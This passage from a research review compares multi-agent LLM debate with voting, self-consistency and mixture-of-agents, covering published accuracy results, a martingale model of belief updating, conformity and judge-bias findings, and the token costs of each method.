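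| Task | One answer | Self-review | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |

Debate scored highest on every task, but its lead over voting is less certain than its lead over a single answer. On GSM8K, debate beat voting by four questions out of 100, which could be chance. The 13-point gap on arithmetic is less likely to be chance. Du and colleagues left out the vote on the factual tasks because free-form responses are hard to compare, but one of those tasks, MMLU, has letter answers that would have been easy to vote on. Debate also used at least six model calls per question, while the vote used three. Later comparisons with equal compute budgets remove this advantage.

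The agents nearly always ended up agreeing. Du and colleagues described them as "agreeable", a trait that may come from training chat models to please their users. A prompt that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. When asked directly, the agents expressed high confidence in all their answers, but they gave up some much more easily than others. They were hardest to persuade on facts that every copy of the model had stated in the same way from the start.

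### How a mistake gets fixed or spreads

One debate printed by Du and colleagues shows an error being corrected. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The second of two agents got this right. The first subtracted the 35 from the emeralds instead of using it to work out the number of rubies, then guessed that there were 40 rubies and arrived at a total of 225.

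After reading the correct solution, the first agent adopted the figure of 140 rubies but still subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. After another exchange, it changed its answer to 595. The first revision looks like real error correction, since the agent took one step from the correct solution and recalculated the rest. The second is harder to interpret because the agent wrote only that it agreed with the other agent and never identified the error in its own emerald calculation.

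Now suppose there are three agents, and two of them start with 560 because both subtracted 35 from the emeralds. The third starts with 595 and reads two worked solutions that agree with each other and differ from its own in a single step. If it rereads the problem, it can keep its answer and point to that step. If it instead treats the agreement as evidence, it changes to 560, and the next round has no disagreement to prompt any agent to check.

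A vote without debate would also have returned 560 here, so the debate only failed to correct the error. The damage is greater when debate overturns a right answer that was winning. If two of five agents correctly say 595 and the other three each give a different wrong answer, 595 wins the vote before the debate but may not win it afterwards.

### Debate with a judge, and answers in layers

In the same month, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) proposed an adversarial version in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted to fix a weakness of self-review, in which a model keeps defending an answer it has committed to. One debater answers, a second has instructions to disagree and give reasons, and a third agent acts as judge. After each round, the judge either accepts an answer as correct or lets the debate continue. If it has accepted none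 after three rounds, it has to extract one from the transcript.

One test of debate used 200 arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. One puzzle asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The obvious answer is three, but the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, so the correct answer is four. GPT-3.5 solved 26.0 percent of the puzzles alone, 27.5 percent with self-review, 29.5 percent with voting and 37.0 percent with debate. GPT-4 alone solved 51.0 percent.

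The adversarial version has done badly on more ordinary questions. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several debate methods on the same models and benchmarks. Across seven text benchmarks, the method of Du and colleagues raised the average score of all five models by 1 to 3 points over a direct answer. The adversarial method lowered the average for all five, including from 51.0 to 38.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 66.2 to 60.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

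The starting accuracy probably explains part of this. An instruction to disagree is useful when three quarters of first answers are wrong, as with the puzzles, and much less useful when most are right. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B both started at about 75 percent on the same mathematics benchmark, and Qwen2.5-7B fell to 40.6 percent while InternLM3-8B rose slightly. A drop that large suggests that some small models can't play the roles properly.

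The judge adds another source of error. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The judge chose the GPT-4 debater's answer 136 times out of 200 when that debater spoke second and 120 times when it spoke first. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own model. But GPT-4 was the stronger debater, so the judge may have chosen its answers because they were better.

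In mixture-of-agents, models use each other's answers to write new ones, without taking opposing sides or voting. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) describes a design with models arranged in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all the proposers' answers and writes a new answer. A single model, the aggregator, then reads the last layer's answers and writes the final one. With two layers of three models and one aggregator, the design uses seven model calls.

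In mixture-of-agents, models pass text forward from one layer to the next instead of returning to their own earlier answers, as debaters do. The method also works for essays and other open-ended tasks, where there are no matching answers to count. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), which introduced it, reports that an aggregator writing a new answer did significantly better than the same model picking one of the proposals, so it was probably combining material from several of them. But the final answer depends on how one model reads the proposals. According to *VeriMoA* (2025), an aggregator that is weak or invents something can lose good solutions between layers, and the quality of the proposers matters more than their variety.

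### Why debate may not raise accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a mathematical model and experiments to separate the effect of exchanging messages from the effect of making several attempts.

In the model, a question has K possible answers, and each agent holds a positive number for each of them, α₁ to α_K. A larger number means that the agent favours that answer more. If answer 1 is the right one, the agent gives it with probability

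p = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

Choi and colleagues call p the agent's belief in the right answer. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these parameters and then draws its answer from that set.)

Voting comes first. Let Δ be the lead of the right answer, meaning its probability minus that of the most likely wrong answer. If N agents answer independently and N is greater than K/Δ², then

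probability that the vote is right ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

The right-hand side approaches 1 as N grows, however small the lead. But with four options and a lead of 0.2, the result guarantees nothing until there are more than 100 agents, far more than debates normally use.

In the debate step, each agent reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's entry in α for each agent that gave it. Suppose five agents face a two-choice question, all with α = (3, 2), where the first entry is for the right answer, so p is 0.6. If four of the five answers are right, every agent moves to (7, 3) and its belief in the right answer rises to 0.7. If only two are right, α becomes (5, 5) and the belief falls to 0.5. On average three are right, which gives (6, 4) and leaves the belief at 0.6.

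The same calculation works in general. Let S be the sum of an agent's α values, n the number of answers it reads, and q the average belief in the right answer among the agents that wrote them. Then

expected new belief = (S × p + n × q) / (S + n)

If q equals p, as it does when identical agents all read each other, the result is p. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. A single debate may drift towards the truth or away from it, but these drifts cancel out over many debates.

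The theorem covers only the average agent, so debate can still make the final vote slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote before any debate is right 68.3 percent of the time. That falls to 66.7 percent after one exchange and 66.2 percent after two. This happens because the agents have all read the same messages, which makes them more likely to be wrong together, even though the average agent is no more likely to be wrong than before.

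Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents on seven benchmarks. The individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts. For Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers scored 76.9 percent on average, against 73.8 after two rounds of debate and 70.5 after five. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4, 69.3 and 67.6. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few benchmarks, including medical questions for Qwen.

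Reading each other's solutions seems to have misled Qwen's agents on arithmetic. Their voted score was 99 percent before debate, 76 after two rounds and 67 after five, while a single agent working alone scored 81. If debate had only made the agents more alike, the voted score should have fallen towards 81 and stopped there.

### What would break the result

The theorem assumes that each agent counts a peer's answer as one unit of evidence, whatever argument comes with it, and that the peers' average belief equals the agent's own. The second assumption fails when the agents differ in ability. Weak agents then improve by reading strong ones, and strong agents get worse by reading weak ones, though Choi and colleagues prove that a suitable group-wide measure still stays level.

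The first assumption matters more, because the case for debate depends on good arguments counting for more than bad ones. Suppose the agents in the example can partly recognise correct reasoning and so count each right answer twice. With three right answers out of five, α goes from (3, 2) to (9, 4), and belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.69. Over several rounds, this would lead most debates to the right answer.

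Several later papers prove versions of this. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent adds its own critique of the discussion to the count, and its belief in the right answer rises on average whenever the critique favours that answer more than the agent did before. The paper proposes training models to produce such critiques. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting messages by confidence has the same effect if confidence is even slightly related to being right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents Choi and colleagues' result alongside another theory, in which a response that fits the truth well raises the expected accuracy of the next round.

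These results are compatible because they start from different assumptions about whether agents can tell a right argument from a wrong one, which no theorem can settle. Choi and colleagues show that exchanging messages has no value without this ability. Agents' judgements must also favour the truth. If wrong answers tend to come with more persuasive arguments, the same mathematics implies that belief in the right answer will fall.

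Du and colleagues observed that debates sometimes reach the right answer even when every agent starts out wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the counting model, an agent still gives some probability to answers that no agent has mentioned, so it can land on the right one by chance when it answers again.

### What happens inside debates

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses might have changed it anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measures this with GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Agents changed 37 percent of their answers when they reconsidered them without seeing anyone else's. They changed 47 percent when they saw their peers' answers but not the reasoning.

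The paper counts a change as strict conformity if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29 percent of the cases where the agent had been stable alone (960 of 3,277), and the rate was almost the same on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Those 960 cases make up 39 percent of all the changes agents made after seeing their peers' choices. Conformity is therefore common, but more than half of the changes in a debate may have other causes. The 29 percent may also be somewhat too high, because an agent that kept its answer once could have changed it if sampled again.

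These figures don't separate good changes from bad ones. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) groups agents by whether their first answer was right and whether they held it alone or in a majority. Agents that began in a correct majority gave the right answer more than 97 percent of the time after the debate. Agents alone in their answer were more likely to keep a right one than to give up a wrong one, which suggests that agents tend to stick with their first answer. The agents did worst when most of the group was wrong, which is when a debate could do better than a vote. Pressure from the majority kept them from correcting themselves.

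Telling the agents to care about accuracy doesn't seem to help. In an experiment reported in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a prompt that offered agents a payoff for each correct answer did not make them significantly less likely to abandon right answers, and in many cases they did so more often. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put a moderator in charge of repeated group discussions. The majority still prevailed over time, even when the moderator had initially opposed it.

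A debate can also fail without any agent giving in to the others. Li and colleagues read 100 failed debates from their benchmark and assigned each to one of four causes. In 65, the agents reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In 17, a correct answer appeared during the debate but the final step missed it. In the other 18, either a correct agent gave way to a wrong consensus, or the debate became repetitive or lost the required format.

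The 65 percent figure shows that shared errors are a bigger problem than peer pressure in these debates, so asking agents to keep their answers when others disagree would fix only a minority of the failures. The 17 cases of a missed answer look easier to fix, since the right answer was already in the transcript. The 65 percent is a share of failures, not of all debates, and it doesn't show that debate caused those errors. If all three agents start from the same false assumption, a single answer or a vote would usually be wrong too.

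Longer debates didn't help either, as accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests levelled off or fell slightly after the first rounds. They report that adding agents helps more, but their evidence is thin. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 53.4 percent with two agents to 56.6 percent with six, but dipped back to 53.4 percent with four.

### Attempts to improve the protocol

Most of the changes that researchers tried in 2025 and 2026 alter how much influence each message has. The simplest is to weight votes by confidence. In ReConcile, a 2024 method, each agent states its confidence and the answer with the largest total weight wins. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule as

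final answer = the y that maximises Σ w(cᵢ), summed over the agents i that voted for y

where cᵢ is the confidence that agent i states and w is a function that corrects for some models being more boastful than others. If two agents vote for A with weights of 0.3 each and one votes for B with a weight of 0.8, B wins.

Confidence can guide a debate only if it is informative, and Du and colleagues' agents had claimed to be sure of everything. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) calculated confidence from the model's token probabilities, adjusted it to match past accuracy, and included it in the messages. In a debate between GPT-4o-mini and a small Microsoft model, Phi, accuracy on MMLU was 83.5 percent with the adjusted scores and 80.1 percent with the raw scores. In other settings, the adjustment made no difference or slightly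 lowered accuracy. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) instead proposes marking an agent's message as reliable if the agent was usually right in similar past debates. This requires a store of past debates with known answers.

A second group of methods removes some messages before the agents read them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, argue against keeping only the most confident ones, because a confident message that repeats the majority view adds little. Their method has another model select the messages that disagree most with each other and with the majority, and passes these on unchanged. It also tells each agent the result of the last vote and how uncertain each message is. They tested four agents over two rounds on six benchmarks, with these average scores:

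| Model | Vote, no debate | Plain debate | Debate with confident messages only | Debate with disagreeing messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 71.1 |

Keeping disagreement gave the best average for all four models. In one arithmetic problem, two of three agents first answered 117 and the third gave the correct answer, 124. The final answer stayed at 117 in plain debate but changed to 124 in the filtered debate.

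The lead over voting is small for the two larger models, and the comparison favours debate because Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of the two rounds. The filter may also contribute less than it appears to. With the smallest model, it kept an average of 3.7 of the 4 messages on arithmetic. On that task, plain debate scored 63.7 percent and the full method 74.7, but adding only the uncertainty scores to plain debate gave 69.7, so about half of the gain came without filtering.

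The order of the messages matters too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that the last messages in the prompt have the most influence, whether they are right or wrong. In one test, they showed a model 40 solutions with the right answer and then added solutions with a wrong one. About 20 were enough to cut its accuracy by half. (*When Order Matters* (2026) describes a bias towards the first speaker, but in debates where agents speak in turn, so the first answer can influence everything said after it.)

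When Zhang and colleagues put the agents with the correct answer last, accuracy rose by up to 24.4 points over plain debate, but this requires knowing the answer in advance. In their practical version, the agents whose answer has the most support go last. This gained between 0 and 9.6 points across nine models and three tasks, usually less than 4.

The largest of those gains mostly recovered accuracy that plain debate had lost. On a logic task, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 86.8 percent with voting, 76.0 with plain debate and 85.2 with reordered debate. Giving the majority more influence undid most of the harm by making the debate behave more like a vote. Choi and colleagues got a similar result when they had agents either keep any answer that matched the majority or adopt the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. After five rounds, the two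 rules raised Qwen's average from 70.8 percent to 75.2 and 75.8, still below the 76.9 it got from voting without debate. A third rule, which stopped agents from changing a right answer once they had found it, reached 82.9. Like Zhang and colleagues' ideal ordering, this rule needs the answer key, but it shows how much accuracy the agents lose by abandoning right answers.

Nguyen and colleagues' filter strengthens the minority and the reordering strengthens the majority, yet both improved on plain debate. Plain debate with small models may be weak enough that many changes help. The two methods should differ most on questions where the majority is wrong, since reordering makes those errors harder to overturn.

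Other proposals concern when to stop a debate. Liang and colleagues' judge could end a debate early, and forcing the debate to continue made translations worse. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) instead ends the debate when the spread of the agents' answers falls below a threshold, without relying on a judge's decision. This saves rounds after the agents agree, but it ends the debate just as quickly when they agree on a wrong answer.

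The same problem affects research that uses agreement as the measure of success. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three agents discussed how world events affect inflation. In one protocol, a judge ranked the agents after the first round, silenced the lowest-ranked and tended to let the higher-ranked speak earlier. The agents' forecasts converged significantly more than in ordinary debate, by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study didn't measure the forecasts' accuracy, so agents that converged on a wrong number would have received the same score as agents that converged on the right one.

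## Does debate beat more samples from one model?

Debate usually does not beat taking more samples from one model. When researchers give one model the same budget as a debate and have it vote over several independent answers, the two methods tend to score about the same, and debate loses more often than it wins. Most of the gain that early papers credited to debate comes from answering the question several times. There are exceptions, but the best evidence for them supports mixture-of-agents more than debate. Nearly all the results come from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

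### What a debate costs

A comparison with a single answer ignores the extra model calls that a debate makes. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues described earlier, two rounds of debate scored about 3 points lower than a vote on average, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer. Whether debate appears to help therefore depends on what it is compared with. The vote also needed fewer model calls, since it used only the answers that the debaters gave before reading each other's.

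Counting calls still understates the cost, because debaters also have to read. Suppose that one answer takes c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of completion. K agents over T rounds produce KT answers, which cost KT(c + ℓ) tokens. In each round after the first, every agent also reads K − 1 answers of ℓ tokens each, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives the number of single samples that the same tokens would buy:

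k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) is the completion's share of a sample's tokens. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.8, this is 6 + 4.8 = 10.8. A fair rival for that debate, measured in tokens, is therefore a vote over about 11 samples, not three or six.

The number of samples equivalent to a debate rises quickly with the number of agents. Five agents over three rounds use the equivalent of 15 + 40r samples, or between 15 and 55 depending on r. If the agents reread every earlier round instead of only the latest one, the formula becomes KT + K²T(T − 1)r/2. For three agents over three rounds with r = 0.8, rereading every earlier round raises the total from 18.6 samples to 30.6.

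The formula counts reading a token the same as writing one, which often makes debate look less efficient than it is. A model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, and companies usually charge less for input than for output.

Debate and voting don't always need equal token budgets for a comparison to be useful. If a vote uses fewer tokens than a debate and scores at least as well, the debate's extra tokens brought no benefit. But to show that debate is better, a comparison must give the vote at least as large a budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi builds this asymmetry into the rules for comparing the two.

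### Early comparisons

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions and recorded each method's dollar cost and number of calls. Debate did not reliably beat self-consistency. With the best settings for each method, Du and colleagues' debate procedure scored 64 percent on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where self-consistency scored 60, but 73 percent on the medical part of MMLU, where self-consistency scored 78. Debate was also more sensitive to its settings. Changing how strongly agents were instructed to agree could greatly improve debate's results, but settings that worked well on one dataset often did badly on another.

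Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, allowing about six calls per question. Each method did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in at most 20 percent of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. Self-consistency did best in most cases where the researchers could use it.

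Their results also explain why debate looked so effective in earlier papers. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3 percent when it answered directly, 74.7 percent with the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, and 80.7 percent when the prompt told it to think step by step. A paper that compared debate only with the direct answer would have reported a gain of about 9 points.

### Tests with matched budgets

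Four studies from 2026 match budgets in different ways. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens, which the agents in a debate had to share. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require a model to connect several facts. Two debaters answered each question and criticised each other's answers, and a final model call combined the results. The study compared this debate with one long chain of thought, not with a vote. These are average percentages for four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

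| Thinking tokens allowed | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Debate beat the single model only at the 100-token limit, which is too low for either method to reason usefully. The limit did not cover the text of the answers, so the debaters may have done some of their reasoning there. At every higher limit, the single model led by 0.6 to 3 points.

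The averages don't show how much the models differed. With 1,000 thinking tokens on MuSiQue, the Llama model scored 40.7 percent alone and 31.5 in debate. With 5,000 tokens on the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 alone and 47.0 in debate. But the Gemini models often stopped thinking well before their token limit when they worked alone, while a debate made them think several times. When Tran and Kiela told Gemini 2.5 Pro to list possible interpretations of the question before it answered, it scored 45.5 working alone, which removed most of debate's lead.

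Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. Messages between agents are derived from the question and any documents supplied with it, so they can't contain more information about the answer than those do. An ideal reader of the full material would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. This is true, but real models miss things in the material they read, and further computation on the same material can help them find what they missed. Debate is one way to use that computation, and only experiments can show whether it is a good one.

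In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to isolate the effect of reading peers' answers. They ran three-round debates between ten copies of a small model. In one control, ten agents revised their own answers without seeing the others', then voted. In another, the agents read solutions to unrelated problems. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with large and unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult science, logic and accounting questions. The figures are percentages.

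| Model and benchmark | One answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

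Debate scored below revising alone in every row and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The two differences for Llama could be due to chance. The first row used 1,017 test problems, compared with 100 in the others.

Qwen scored 25.6 percent when it gave one short answer and 61.0 percent when ten agents voted after three tries each. The score rose just as much when the agents read solutions to unrelated problems, so the extra attempts probably account for most of the gain, and it is not good evidence that self-correction works.

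The repair and breakage rates show two ways a debate can fail. Qwen's debaters on GSM-Hard repaired 18.8 percent of wrong answers and broke only 6.9 percent of right ones, yet the team did worse than the agents that revised alone. The likely reason is that reading their peers' answers made the agents more alike, which weakens a vote. On average, 83.5 percent of them ended on the same answer, compared with 73.0 percent when they worked alone. On the same benchmark, Ministral's agents dropped 70.0 percent of their right answers after reading their peers' and agreed less than before, which suggests that the longer prompt confused them.

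*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran the broadest of these tests, on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. It compared a three-round debate among three agents against a vote over nine samples, so each method produced nine answers. Each score is an average over the 23 models, on 100 questions per task or 40 biographies.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine samples |
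|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonSenseQA, by 3.3 to 6.6 points. Compared with a vote among nine samples from one model, debate had no advantage on GSM8K or MMLU and did worse on CommonSenseQA. The biography row gives the share of checkable claims that were correct. It is harder to interpret because the researchers pooled the claims from nine biographies instead of taking a vote, as they did for the other tasks.

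Debate did not win this comparison, even though it had the larger token budget. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. The formula for agents that reread the full transcript gives the same token ratio when r is 0.8.

The agents gained something from reading each other's answers. Across all the debates, 7.6 percent of the agents' answers changed for the better and 4.0 percent for the worse. In a further test with ten teams of mixed models, accuracy was 84.6 percent before the agents read each other's answers, rose to 87.2 percent after one exchange, and then stayed flat. However, putting the same effort into more samples helped at least as much as the first exchange.

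Ferreira and colleagues also found that small context windows can make debate look worse than it is. In one of their comparisons, debate at first trailed voting by 1.8 points. Five models that reason at length had filled their context windows with the transcript and had no room left to answer, so they returned nothing, which the scoring program marked as wrong. When the researchers reran those debates with a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. The same problem may have lowered debate's scores in other studies that ran such models in small windows.

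Nguyen and colleagues gave self-consistency and debate the same token budget in each of 980 settings. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93 percent of them, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5 percent. The gap was widest when tokens were scarce and almost disappeared when they were plentiful, as expected if debate's main handicap is the tokens its agents spend reading each other's answers.

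Debate and voting can have nearly the same average score but differ on many individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave several open models equal limits and found debate slightly ahead of voting overall, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. If a program could predict the wins, it could use debate only on those questions. The study's program used three initial votes to identify questions where debate was safe, but it could not identify those where debate was useful.

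### The main result in favour of debate

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, came to the opposite conclusion. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and varied the number of samples, agents, rounds and layers. Their budget was estimated computing time, which includes the arithmetic and the time to move the model's parameters through memory. A single answer scored 64.3 percent. With up to about 20 times that computing time, the best results were:

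- 68.7 percent for a vote over ten samples
- 70.0 percent for a debate with four agents and two rounds
- 71.4 percent for mixture-of-agents with five models and four layers

Debate therefore scored 1.3 points higher than voting, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher than voting. Voting stopped improving after about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest size tested. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because each mixture-of-agents layer reads only the layer before it, so adding layers does not lengthen the prompt, whereas debaters' prompts include their earlier exchanges. Extra debate rounds did not help on this benchmark, and a single model's refined answers scored worse than its first attempts.

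The margin of error on each score is about 3 points, which is more than either lead. The researchers also chose each method's best setting on the same questions they used to compare the methods. This favours debate and mixture-of-agents, which had more chances of a lucky high score because they have two settings to vary and voting has only one.

However, the result is stronger than the three best scores suggest, because mixture-of-agents did well across neighbouring settings. Similar patterns appeared on a second benchmark. Mixture-of-agents probably has a small real advantage with this model, but the evidence for debate is much weaker.

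### An audit and a direct test

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies, including those of Smit and colleagues; Zhang, Cui and colleagues; Tran and Kiela; and Wunderlich and colleagues. Five of the nine compared multi-agent systems with both a single answer and a vote. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 it did not beat the vote. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single answer were larger than chance could easily explain.

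Across all comparisons with a vote or an equal budget, the multi-agent systems trailed by an average of 4.2 points and failed to lead in 74 percent of cases. The size of that deficit depends on a few papers. It falls to 2.9 points without Zhang, Cui and colleagues, who supplied 180 of the 516 system configurations. It was 1.2 points where studies enforced an equal budget of some kind, but only two did.

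Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the nine papers by hand, and six of them were written to question multi-agent methods. The audit is good evidence that a weak baseline inflates results, because that comparison takes place within each study. But a different choice of papers could give a different average, so the audit doesn't reliably show how often multi-agent systems help in general.

The same work includes a new experiment in which five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions over three rounds. Debate scored 56.7 percent using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1 percent using 13,982. Given the uncertainty, debate could still be better than voting by up to 3.5 points. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

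The agents scored 55.0 percent when they read messages about unrelated questions, so what their peers wrote about the actual question made little difference. Voting after the first round and skipping the debate would have used 78 percent fewer tokens and lowered the score by an estimated 0.8 points, well within the noise.

The largest difference was in how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer. Debates ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4 percent of questions (41 of 250), compared with 2.4 percent (6 of 250) for five independent answers. Accuracy was about the same, so this difference may matter more in practice than the scores do. Agreement among five independent answers is a good reason to trust them, but agreement after a debate is much weaker evidence. A system that refers questions to a human only when its agents disagree would miss many more errors if they debated first.

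These results come from one small 2024 model on one benchmark. The exact rates will differ for other models, but agreement also rose in the debates Bertalanič and Fortuna ran with Qwen and Llama.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure the budget differently. Counting every token puts debate at a disadvantage because its agents read a lot of text, as in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Reading adds less to a budget measured in computing time, which helps the multi-agent methods in the results of Wunderlich and colleagues. But the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Tran and Kiela left reading out of the budget and Ferreira and colleagues counted only the number of answers, yet neither study found an overall advantage for debate.

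The strength of the model probably also matters. On MMLU-Pro, mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7 points with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and lost by 7.2 with the 8-billion version. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of layers. But a model that combines several answers has to recognise which parts are right, and a small model may be bad at that. If so, debate could do better with the strongest current models than these studies suggest. Those models also make fewer errors on standard benchmarks, which leaves less room for improvement. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra computation of any kind added 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 on hard ones, so a benchmark that a model has nearly mastered is a poor test of either method.

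Researchers also choose settings differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues ran each debate method at a standard size, while Wunderlich and colleagues searched for the best size. Using a standard size may underrate a method that needs tuning, and searching for the best size may overrate it. Chance alone would also produce some results for and against debate if the true differences are perhaps one or two points and the tests have a few hundred questions.

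Most of the negative evidence concerns one design, a full exchange of messages followed by a vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that the field had settled on this design more by convention than through systematic comparison. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame the goals that researchers give the agents. Debaters that compete to win produce misleading arguments, and debaters that seek consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Their alternative asks agents to cooperate by contributing informative and truthful messages. In tests with pairs of different models, it was better at finding errors than earlier debate methods. That is a reason to keep working on the design, but earlier debate methods are easier to beat than a vote among one model's samples with the same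 budget.

### Teams of different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which mixing models may reduce. Zhang, Cui and colleagues proposed this in 2025 after their negative results. When they drew each agent's model at random from a varied set, all the debate methods they tested improved.

The difficulty is that mixing models changes the average ability of the team as well as the variety of its errors. Suppose one model is right 80 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time, and that their errors are completely independent. The majority is right in two cases: the strong model is right and at least one weak model agrees, or the strong model is wrong and both weak ones are right. The total is

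0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.672 + 0.072 = 0.744

The team does worse than its best member alone, even when its members' errors are perfectly varied. A fair test of mixing models therefore compares their debate with both the strongest model using the whole budget and a vote among the same models without debate.

Ferreira and colleagues ran the second test with 80 teams of three different models. Debate scored 1.04 points below a vote over nine samples from the same three models and won 83 of 320 comparisons. When they repeated the test with different questions, debate scored 0.93 points below the vote. Teams of four different models did about as well in debate as in a vote, and in one case debate did better by 2.8 points on MMLU.

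Mixing different models still helped. Some teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by 10 points or more on knowledge questions, but a vote among the same models gained even more. Mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of wrong majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models. A team's accuracy mainly followed the ability of its members, from 93.7 percent for three strong models to 75.6 percent for three weak ones.

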